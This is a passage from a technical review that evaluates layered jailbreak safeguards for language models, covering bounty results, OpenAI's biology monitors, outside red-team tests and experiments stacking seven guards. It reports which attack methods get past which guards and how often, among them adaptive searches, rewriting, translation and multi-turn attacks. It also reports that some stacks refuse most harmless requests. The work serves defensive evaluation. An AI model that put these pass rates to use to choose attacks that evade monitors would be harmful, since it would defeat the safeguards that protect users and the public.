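The probe cascade has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four. But the interval around its rate contains the measured rates of the other three designs. If the probe cascade and the separate classifiers were equally vulnerable per query, the probe cascade would still account for at most one of their 14 combined discoveries about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% when the probe cascade is compared with the exchange classifier and 11% when it is compared with the two-stage cascade.

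Pooling the three newer designs makes the evidence stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer designs would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is moderate evidence that they are harder to break, but the counts are almost no help in ranking the three. Distinguishing true rates of 8.8 and 5.1 per million with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take nearly eight million queries per system.

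The tests also changed between rounds. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with their grading checklists. These changes probably made attacks more effective, so the newer designs may be better than the comparison suggests. But participants no longer needed credits to send queries. If they sent more careless ones as a result, the rate per query would fall even if the safeguards were no better.

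The time taken to find vulnerabilities isn't enough to rank the designs either. The one success against the probe cascade took 30 hours, the longest "minimum discovery time" of any design. But a minimum tends to fall with more discoveries, so a system with one discovery has an advantage on this measure over a system with 13.

Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the probe cascade that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. If attackers of similar skill could find one every 580 hours on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

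The bounty participants may not have been the most capable attackers. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In their ICLR abstract, they cite more than 560,000 queries to this cascade as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks, but given the footnote, that evidence applies only to the bounty participants. The paper has no similar note about the probe cascade, which may be stronger or may have faced fewer expert attacks.

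### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade to block help with biological weapons, but its first stage checks for a topic rather than signs of harm. The GPT-5 system card, a safety document from August 2025, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category in a list of biological threats the content falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitors check users' messages, the model's calls to external tools and its final answers.

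A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a simple classifier may be enough for the first stage. The disadvantage is that every biology student's homework question goes to the expensive one. OpenAI published these results from its own tests:

| Monitor | What it has to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
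| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The cascade would catch about 80% of attacks if both recall figures applied to the same set, with the second measured on the attacks that the first stage passed to the second. This isn't a good estimate for real attacks, because OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The results also predate GPT-5, because OpenAI tested the monitors for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and reused them without further testing.

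OpenAI chose high recall over precision, and about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged in this test was acceptable. That share would differ in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are rarer but most harmless ones are also easier to judge.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for what it classifies as "High" cyber capability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

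OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how the model responds to biology requests without the monitors. Astra's responses to the most severe requests were safe 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The card also includes a separate set of fixed jailbreaks. Attacker models designed these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so a comparison with those models favours Astra. OpenAI reduced the overlap with Astra's training by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in that training.

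OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that their errors will be less correlated. Anthropic sought the same benefit by combining a probe with an external classifier. Separate training doesn't guarantee this, since the two training sets may have the same gaps. A direct test would be to count the attacks that get past both the model and the monitors.

### Outside tests of deployed safeguards

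Outside groups also tested GPT-5's safeguards before or around its release. These are their results as OpenAI reports them in the system card.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, a safety research group | 80 hours over one week | No attack got a high-quality answer past every layer; one possible attack did so with much poorer answers |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 28,367 attempts through its public platform | 277 reported jailbreaks; the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 that OpenAI reviewed |
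| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Attacks with inside information about the monitors | Several jailbreaks of the model; one got past every layer |

OpenAI concluded that the other two jailbreaks in the Gray Swan sample were grading errors, so the monitor would have blocked every real jailbreak it reviewed. However, the 60 examples covered only six types of jailbreak, ten of each. If examples of the same type resemble each other, the result is closer to six independent tests than to 60.

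AISI, a government body, had details of the monitors' design and could read their reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI says it was patching the jailbreak that defeated every layer, and that developing it in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. Repeated attempts can therefore expose an attacker even if the last one succeeds, but only if the company can link them to one user.

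AISI's staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These attacks reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI doesn't list the systems, so this can't be counted as a result for Anthropic's probe cascade.

The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one on biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one. The roughly 40-fold increase comes from only one attack on each system. A publicly known weakness worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new technique, so a single lucky discovery could have changed the ratio greatly.

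In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI estimated that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much companies invest in their defences and which systems they choose to protect.

AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biological misuse, even on the same model, because companies may build a monitor for only one kind of danger. Anthropic's results for CBRN questions and OpenAI's for biology therefore don't show how well their models resist requests about fraud or harassment. Even within one kind of misuse, AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

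Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't.

A cascade with a small language model as its first stage has this weakness, because attacks that the small model doesn't understand may never reach the stronger one. An activation probe may be less exposed, since it reads the activations of the model that understood the request. It is an open question whether a probe can use that information in languages missing from its training data. A developer could test this by translating the same attacks and harmless questions into those languages.

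## Seven safeguards stacked on one model

Anthropic combined a probe with an external classifier partly because the two seemed to miss different attacks. Most layered safeguards are built in the same hope that one layer will catch what another misses. Engineers call this principle defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a nuclear plant, which needs surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment so that it stays safe when one protection fails.

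Extra layers help only if they stop attacks that the others miss. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by stacking seven safeguards around one model, any of which could veto. The full stack let through 2% of attacks, compared with only 3% for its best safeguard alone, and it refused 83% of harmless requests.

### How correlated misses weaken a stack

Let X₁ be 1 if the first layer misses an attack and 0 if it stops it, and let X₂ be the same for the second layer. Both layers miss when the product X₁X₂ is 1, so their joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the averages are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation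 of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers miss 20% and 10% of attacks, the standard deviations of their misses are 0.4 and 0.3, and their joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.67 | 0.10 |

With no correlation, the pair misses 2% of attacks. At a correlation of 0.5 it misses 8%, only slightly better than the 10% that the stronger layer misses alone. The pair can't miss more than that 10%, so 0.67 is the highest correlation these two layers can have, and at that value the weaker layer adds nothing. This maximum depends on the miss rates, so it is risky to compare correlations between pairs of very different strength.

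Layers can also share a single weakness. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, derives a limit for this case. Suppose 2% of attacks defeat every layer, and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest. Two layers then miss 2.98% of all attacks and three miss 2.10%, but adding more layers cannot bring the rate below 2%.

### The stack and the attacks

The seven safeguards run in a fixed order, with the quick checks on the text before the guard model.

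| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with a stretch of improbable text |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations from the middle of the network |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations from an earlier layer |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model with 8 billion parameters to judge the prompt and answer |
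| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that make the model more inclined to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority group, as SmoothLLM does |

The priming prompt and the aggregator never block anything themselves. They change what the model receives or which answer the user gets.

Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna-7B-v1.5 in their main experiment and Llama-2-7b-chat, a more resistant model, in a second. They used 100 harmful requests ("behaviours") from JailbreakBench and repeated each adaptive attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag about 1% of harmless instructions from an outside dataset.

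Both adaptive attacks search for a prompt that gets past the safeguard in place. The genetic search recombines pieces of fluent text, while the rewriting attack uses a second language model to reword the request based on the target's reply. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, compared with 24 for the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a fixed optimised suffix and the undisguised requests.

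They then asked three questions about how the safeguards fail together:

- Same behaviours: when an attacker adapts to each safeguard separately, do the attacks succeed on the same harmful requests?
- Same prompts: when two safeguards receive an identical prompt, do they both miss it?
- Assembled system: how often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack?

The formula for joint misses applies when every layer is given the same prompts, since a prompt has to get past every layer of a veto stack. But developers deploy the layers as one system, and an attacker can adapt to that system.

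### What each safeguard did alone

The table shows the share of prompts that each safeguard blocked and the attack success rate on Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Suffix prompts blocked | Genetic-search prompts blocked | Success, genetic search | Success, rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 100% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 74% | 24% |
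| Middle-layer probe | 22% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | – | – | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | 65% | 19% |

The likelihood filter cut the suffix attack's success from 32% to zero but made no clear difference to either adaptive attack. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the plain requests but none of the genetic search's prompts. The early-layer probe detected harm poorly. Its AUROC was 0.643 for separating harmful from harmless requests but 0.866 for separating two harmless collections, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

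The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, which would make it the obvious choice if that were the only test. But the rewriting attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. A larger search can't explain the difference, because the rewriting attack tried a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to the guard classifying the genetic search's recombined text as a jailbreak attempt but the attacker model's rewritten requests as harmless.

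They add that the guard isn't useless, because 81% of the rewriting attacks failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard. That is nine fewer successes in 300 attempts, which could easily be chance. The attacker adapted to the guard and to the bare model separately, though, so the guard may have stopped more than this comparison suggests. Running both on identical prompts from the rewriting attack would show whether it did.

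The priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the genetic search, but it cut the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%, the lowest rate of any safeguard. A developer choosing a single layer would pick the guard if they tested only with the genetic search, but the priming prompt if they tested only with the rewriting attack.

### Failures on the same behaviours

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the safeguards by which of the 100 behaviours the genetic search had achieved against each one. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model. By themselves, these figures suggest that the safeguards share blind spots.

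A control experiment undermines that reading. The researchers ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The correlations between runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62, so separate runs succeed on many of the same behaviours even without a safeguard. Ten of the 15 safeguard pairs had correlations below 0.62, and the highest exceeded it by only 0.026. The three control values differ by up to 0.094, so an excess of 0.026 is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

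Differences in difficulty between behaviours can produce such a correlation. Suppose an attack succeeds 95% of the time on each of 70 easy behaviours and 20% of the time on each of 30 hard ones. It succeeds on 72.5% of attempts overall, and the outcomes of two independent runs have a correlation of 0.59, even though the runs share only the list of behaviours. In the real data, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 once Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unguarded model.

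The safeguards still fail on many of the same behaviours, which reduces the value of stacking them, whatever the reason. The control shows only that the experiment gives no basis for attributing those failures to the safeguards' mechanisms. The result was similar with the rewriting attack, where the control averaged 0.30 and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.03.

An earlier version of the work shows how much the control matters. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, ran each attack once and found positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. They concluded that the safeguards fail together because they all surround the same model, whose refusals depend on the opening words of its answer. The newer version neither confirms nor rules out that explanation. Testing it would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same. If the explanation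 is right, training the model to refuse later in an answer, as Qi and colleagues did, should lower the correlation between the safeguards.

The guard model's correlations with the other six safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but low correlation doesn't show diversity when miss rates differ widely. The joint-miss formula limits the correlation between a safeguard that misses 3% and one that misses 72% to about 0.11, which is what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for the guard and the likelihood filter. The filter therefore failed on essentially every behaviour where the guard failed, so it gave the guard no useful backup.

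### Failures on the same prompts

To test the safeguards on identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each safeguard and one against unguarded Vicuna. They gave every prompt to every safeguard and to unguarded Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Attack success | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
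| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe correlated perfectly with each other because neither blocked a single prompt. On these inputs, both were equivalent to having no safeguard, as the last column shows. Without that column, the correlation could look like a shared blind spot, which would be surprising because the filter examines the wording and the probe examines the activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unguarded model in any such test.

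Four of the seven safeguards barely changed the outcomes for these prompts. Most of the correlations between pairs therefore depend on how often each detector fires at its threshold, and are little evidence of whether the detectors work in similar ways. Lowering a threshold could change the correlations even if the detectors stayed the same.

The same data help to explain why prompts adapted to one safeguard usually worked against the others. Excluding the guard, attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they had targeted and 69.5% against the rest. Most of the safeguards were letting everything through, so the attacks had little to adapt to. These results come from a single repeat, so they lack the control that the comparison of behaviours had.

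### Attacks on the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the genetic search against the whole stack, the stack without the guard, and four pairs. They compared each result with a prediction from the separate tests, which was the share of behaviours on which every member had failed when attacked alone.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against strongest member alone |
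|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack did somewhat better than the aggregator, its strongest member. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the stack (95% interval 51–62%) and 65% against the aggregator (59–70%). The intervals overlap, so the size of that gain is uncertain. With the guard included, attackers succeeded seven times in 300 attempts against the stack and nine times against the guard alone. Because the guard alone stopped nearly every attack, a test of this size can't show whether the other six layers help.

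The prediction was too optimistic in every case where the comparison could detect a difference. For the six-layer stack, a ten-point gap would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0018). Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards that testing each one separately can't detect.

Luck in the attack may explain much of the gap instead. The prediction counts a behaviour as protected if any one of the separate attacks failed on it, even if that attack would have succeeded on another try. If two runs against the unguarded model each succeeded on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on about 67%. The method would predict that 67% for a model with no safeguards, which is seven points too low. The prediction was also 67% for the two probes, which blocked none of the prompts that the genetic search found in their separate tests.

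The bias grows with the number of layers. In the invented example with easy and hard behaviours, six independent runs would all succeed on only 51% of behaviours, although the true success rate is 72.5%. Six safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to cut the success rate by more than 20 points. A developer can avoid this bias by attacking the assembled stack, and researchers could measure it by combining six runs against an unguarded model in the same way.

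Even a direct attack on a stack can give a misleading result. In the earlier version of the study, the genetic search found no prompt that got past a six-layer stack without the guard, on any of the 100 behaviours. The newer version reports a 57% success rate against the same types of layer. Between versions, the researchers recalibrated the thresholds on outside data and changed how they ran the searches, and either change could have contributed to the difference. When a search finds nothing, it may have been too weak, or the thresholds may have been too strict for ordinary use.

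### The cost in false refusals

Without any safeguard, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts that JailbreakBench pairs with its harmful ones. The table shows the refusal rate with each safeguard, which includes the model's own refusals.

| Safeguard or stack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% |
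| Middle-layer probe | 26% |
| Guard model | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% |
| Seven safeguards, predicted | 60% |
| Seven safeguards, measured | 83% |

Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The full stack refused all of those and 23 more. Luck in the attack search can't explain the extra 23, because harmless prompts involve no search and the result was the same in all three repeats. Interaction between the safeguards is a much better explanation here than it is for attack success. The priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator then takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt, so together they can turn a borderline answer into a refusal.

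The safeguards' separate refusals overlapped. If they had been independent, the predicted refusal rate would have been 81%. This overlap would normally reduce how often a stack refuses users, but combining the safeguards caused extra refusals that more than offset the reduction.

Refusal rates on the matched prompts allow a fair comparison between configurations, but they don't estimate refusals in ordinary use because the prompts are deliberately close to harmful subjects. The guard alone refused 26% of the prompts and let through 3% of the genetic-search attacks. Adding the other six safeguards raised refusals to 83% and prevented two more successes in 300 attempts. Removing the guard from the full stack lowered refusals by only one point, to 82%, but raised attack success to 57%. The full stack answered two of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

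### A more resistant model

On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded in 15% of attempts with no safeguard and in none of 300 attempts against the seven-layer stack. However, the stack also refused every harmless prompt in both collections. A program that refused all requests would have produced the same results, so the zero success rate is not evidence that the stack works. Much of the over-refusal comes from the model itself, which refused half of the matched harmless prompts without any safeguard.

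Without the guard, attacks succeeded against the remaining six layers 6.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 1.3%. With the priming prompt alone, 5.3% of attacks succeeded, so adding the other five layers brought no measurable benefit.

As with GradSafe and JBShield on Llama-3, the number of prompts a safeguard blocked on Llama-2 was a poor guide to the harm it prevented. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but its correlation with the unguarded model was still 0.965 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, so its correlation was lower, at 0.520.

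The attack succeeded 50% of the time against Llama-2 with the perturbation aggregator and 15% of the time against the unguarded model, but most of that difference came from the prompts. When the researchers gave the aggregator's prompts to the unguarded model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% for the aggregator in the same test. The remaining difference could be chance (p = 0.09) or a real weakness. If altering a prompt makes the model less likely to refuse, most copies will get compliant answers and the majority vote will return one of them.

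### How far the results apply

Both models have seven billion parameters, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current commercial systems. The experiment was possible because Vicuna's safety training is weak, and calculating correlations requires both successes and failures. On Llama-2, the control correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison. The method is therefore least informative for strong safeguards, which are the main ones developers want to evaluate.

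Every attack was a single message. A stack that checks each message separately might do worse against an attack spread over a conversation, while one that checks the whole conversation could detect signs that a single prompt doesn't contain. Each adaptive attack also used a fixed strategy, whereas a person could try both and keep whichever worked. At least one of the two attacks succeeded against the guard model in 64 of the 300 pairings of behaviour and repeat, or 21%.

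One author was the only person to check the automated grader's labels. Using that author's labels where they existed lowered the control correlation from 0.620 to 0.594. No pair of safeguards then had a correlation above the control, and pairs that included the guard were already far below it. The conclusion about shared mechanisms therefore doesn't depend on which labels are right, but small differences between the six weaker safeguards might.

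### Other combinations of layers

Stacking worked better in a study with different attacks and stronger layers. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of guards on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with five single-message attacks. They measured the average percentage by which each combination reduced attack success.

| Where the guards ran | One guard | Another guard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
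| On the prompt | Prompt Guard, 54.0% | WildGuard, 79.9% | 86.7% |
| On the prompt and answer | Llama Guard, 67.0% | WildGuard, 70.8% | 83.7% |

Both pairs did better than their stronger member alone, but by less than they would have if the guards failed independently. In that case, Prompt Guard and WildGuard together would leave about 9% of the original attack success, but they left 13%. This is a rough check, because the figures are averages over different attacks. The guards also rejected harmless prompts much less often than Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack did. In a later test on two newer models, the same pair rejected 1.2% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and larger combinations rejected about 8%.

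Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unguarded models and didn't adapt them to the guards, so, as they acknowledge, their tests may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Their pairs also contained two guards that each stopped a good share of the attacks, while three of Alotaibi and Ahmed's four pairs contained no safeguard that clearly reduced the genetic search's success. Either difference could explain the better results, and running an adaptive search against Prompt Guard and WildGuard together would help show which one does. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports 71% success on catastrophic-risk requests against a layered pipeline that conventional attacks never got past.

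Layers that work in very different ways may overlap less. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, before they run. One layer matched each action against 174 hand-written rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 dangerous actions, but no attacker adapted to the layers.

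| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses, if independent | Joint misses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43 by the joint-miss formula. Errors overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, so choosing a judge from another company was not enough to make the errors independent. Difficulty explains part of the overlap, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Yang estimates that it explains 32% to 62%, depending on how he measures difficulty and how he counts actions that a judge sends to a human.

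The figures for the rules and the judge are consistent with independence, but Yang's formal tests failed to establish it. He also developed the rule layer, and the test actions come from the same project. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, the overlap between the rules and the judges was about midway between complete and none. The rules were also weak on unfamiliar subjects, missing 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

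Improving one layer's score didn't always improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to a human as misses. But when the rules were combined with any three of the four judges, the stack caught exactly the same actions as before, because the judges had already stopped every additional action the new rules caught.

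## Choosing and testing a set of layers

A developer choosing two guards can often find a pass rate for each but no measure of how often both miss the same attack. If both guards were tested on the same prompts, those pass rates still set a best and worst case for the pair. Wang and colleagues published the rates needed to calculate these limits for Prompt Guard and SelfDefend. Prompt Guard is the small classifier that recognises typical jailbreak wording. SelfDefend has a second language model examine the prompt while the protected model works on it. Its "intent" version, used here, summarises what the user wants and then judges whether that is harmful.

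### Limits on what a pair can miss

In a veto stack, an attack gets through only if both guards pass it. If the guards pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Of 100 DrAttack prompts made for Llama-3, Prompt Guard let through 94 and SelfDefend let through 13. Together they would let through seven if SelfDefend missed all six prompts that Prompt Guard flagged, and 13 if it caught all six.

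The table gives each guard's pass rate on the Llama-3 tests and the possible pass rates for two ways of combining the guards. In the veto stack, either guard can block a prompt. In the cascade, SelfDefend checks only the prompts that Prompt Guard flags, so the system blocks a prompt only if both flag it.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | SelfDefend | Veto stack | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 0% | 28.5% | 0% | 28.5% |
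| GCG | 8% | 7% | 0–7% | 8–15% |
| AutoDAN | 42% | 13% | 0–13% | 42–55% |
| DrAttack | 94% | 13% | 7–13% | 94–100% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | 100% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 100% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 99.5% | 76.7% | 76.2–76.7% | 99.5–100% |

When added to SelfDefend as a veto, Prompt Guard catches the 285 in-the-wild prompts that SelfDefend missed, 22 of which led to harmful answers. But two large gaps remain, because Prompt Guard catches none of the Bengali prompts and at most three of the 600 ActorAttack prompts.

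A developer protecting Llama-3 should work on the multi-turn gap before the translation gap. With SelfDefend in place, Llama-3 gave 91 harmful answers to ActorAttack and about 10 to the Bengali prompts. Translation is a more urgent problem for Vicuna than for Llama-3, because Vicuna gave about 40 harmful answers to the same Bengali prompts.

The calculation excludes TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming because these attacks adapt as they run, so the two guards faced different prompts. The limits also don't apply to an attacker who adapts to the pair, because the prompts are no longer the ones tested. None of the 1,000 in-the-wild prompts passed both guards, but that 0% doesn't cover someone who keeps rewriting a role-play prompt to get it through. X-Teaming got past Prompt Guard in every attempt and past SelfDefend in 97%, so an attack adapted to both could plausibly succeed almost as often.

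### Choosing by the attacks left uncovered

A guard's average score is a poor basis for choosing the second layer, because part of that score may come from attacks that the first layer already stops. Suppose a developer runs Prompt Guard and is considering WildGuard or SelfDefend as a second check on prompts. WildGuard lets through slightly fewer attacks on average over the nine attack types, at 35.2% compared with SelfDefend's 36.1%. One of its biggest advantages is on in-the-wild prompts, where it lets through 3.3% and SelfDefend 28.5%, but Prompt Guard already blocks all of those. On DrAttack, which Prompt Guard mostly misses, WildGuard lets through 50% and SelfDefend 13%.

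Averaged over the six attacks in the table, Prompt Guard and SelfDefend together would let through at most 28%, while Prompt Guard and WildGuard would let through at least 33%. SelfDefend is therefore the better addition to Prompt Guard for these attacks, however the classifiers' errors overlap. A developer who expects a different mix of attacks would need to reweight the results.

A third layer would need to address ActorAttack. Every guard in the review that judged only the prompt or the model's reaction to it let through about 65% or more of these attacks. Guards that read the answer had more information. When GuardReasoner checked the answers, ActorAttack succeeded in 10.7% of attempts, compared with 22.7% for Llama-3 alone. However, GuardReasoner was among the slowest guards and needed the most memory.

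This method covers only attacks that somebody has already collected. A developer can check how serious this limitation is by leaving one attack family out when choosing the layers, then testing the finished system on it. If the system fails badly, its results on familiar families probably overstate how well it will handle new ones.

### One budget for false refusals

Users don't care which component refused a harmless request, so the developer should set one limit for the whole system and divide it among the layers. If no layer changes the prompt, the system's false-refusal rate can't exceed the sum of the layers' separate rates. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model itself refuses 0.4% of harmless requests. Two guards with false-positive rates of 0.3% each will keep the system within the limit. If they often flag the same harmless prompts, the system's rate will be below 1%, and the developer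 can make the guards stricter.

SelfDefend would use most of such a budget. Wang and colleagues' normalised scores imply false-positive rates on OR-Bench of roughly 9% for SelfDefend and 2% for Prompt Guard, if the lowest rate of any guard was close to zero. A veto stack of the two would flag 9–11% of these prompts. The rates should be lower in ordinary use, where fewer harmless prompts sound suspicious, but the developer still has to measure them on real traffic.

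### Which layers block and which escalate

The cascade column in the table shows that two guards can stop far fewer attacks when they are arranged badly. SelfDefend alone stops 87% of DrAttack prompts. If it read only the prompts that Prompt Guard flagged, the system would stop at most 6%. Guards that catch different attacks should therefore each check all the traffic. A cascade works better when the first stage screens for the same kinds of harm as the second with less compute, and when its threshold is low enough to flag nearly every attack.

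A layer can block requests by itself if its false-positive rate fits within its share of the budget. If it doesn't, the layer can still send the requests it flags to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. In this example, Prompt Guard might block prompts outright, while SelfDefend sends the prompts it flags to a classifier that also checks the answer. That would reduce false refusals, but the system would miss any attack that SelfDefend flags and the second classifier clears. The developer should test the second classifier on the attacks that only SelfDefend catches.

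Human review that takes hours is useful for deciding whether to restrict an account and for collecting retraining examples, but it can't replace blocking if the user has already received the answer.

### Testing the assembled system

The developer has to attack the finished system, because testing its parts separately can give badly wrong results, as it did for false refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. A single attack method isn't enough, because their guard model was much weaker against a second method.

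A reasonable test would include an automated search, an attacker model that rewrites requests in fluent language, a multi-turn attack and a disguise such as translation. It would also need harmless requests in the same form as each attack, so that a guard can't score well by blocking, say, all Bengali text.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of the finished product. Comparing the first two results shows how much harm the safeguards prevent, rather than how many prompts they flag. The institute also recommends giving testers at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If testers have less time or expertise than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task.

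The test also needs enough attempts from each attack family. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. The rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 failed attempts, or 14% after 20, so a few attempts at each of many families provide little assurance about any one of them. Repeated attempts at the same request aren't fully independent, so they count for less.

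The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests. To support a claim that the system refuses fewer than 0.1% of them, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a refusal, or more if the system refused a few.

### When to test again

Changing the protected model can weaken a guard even if the attack prompts stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested both of their models with the same in-the-wild prompts, which makes this effect easy to isolate.

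| Guard | Information it uses | Pass rate, Llama-3 | Pass rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | The protected model's gradients | 59.9% | 99.4% |
| GradientCuff | The protected model's replies and refusal signals | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| SelfDefend | The prompt | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| Prompt Guard | The prompt | 0% | 0% |

The researchers think these two methods did worse on Vicuna because both rely on the protected model's internal representations and safety training. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to retest any such layer from the beginning.

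Guards that read only text also need retesting, because the same misses do more harm when the new model is easier to jailbreak.

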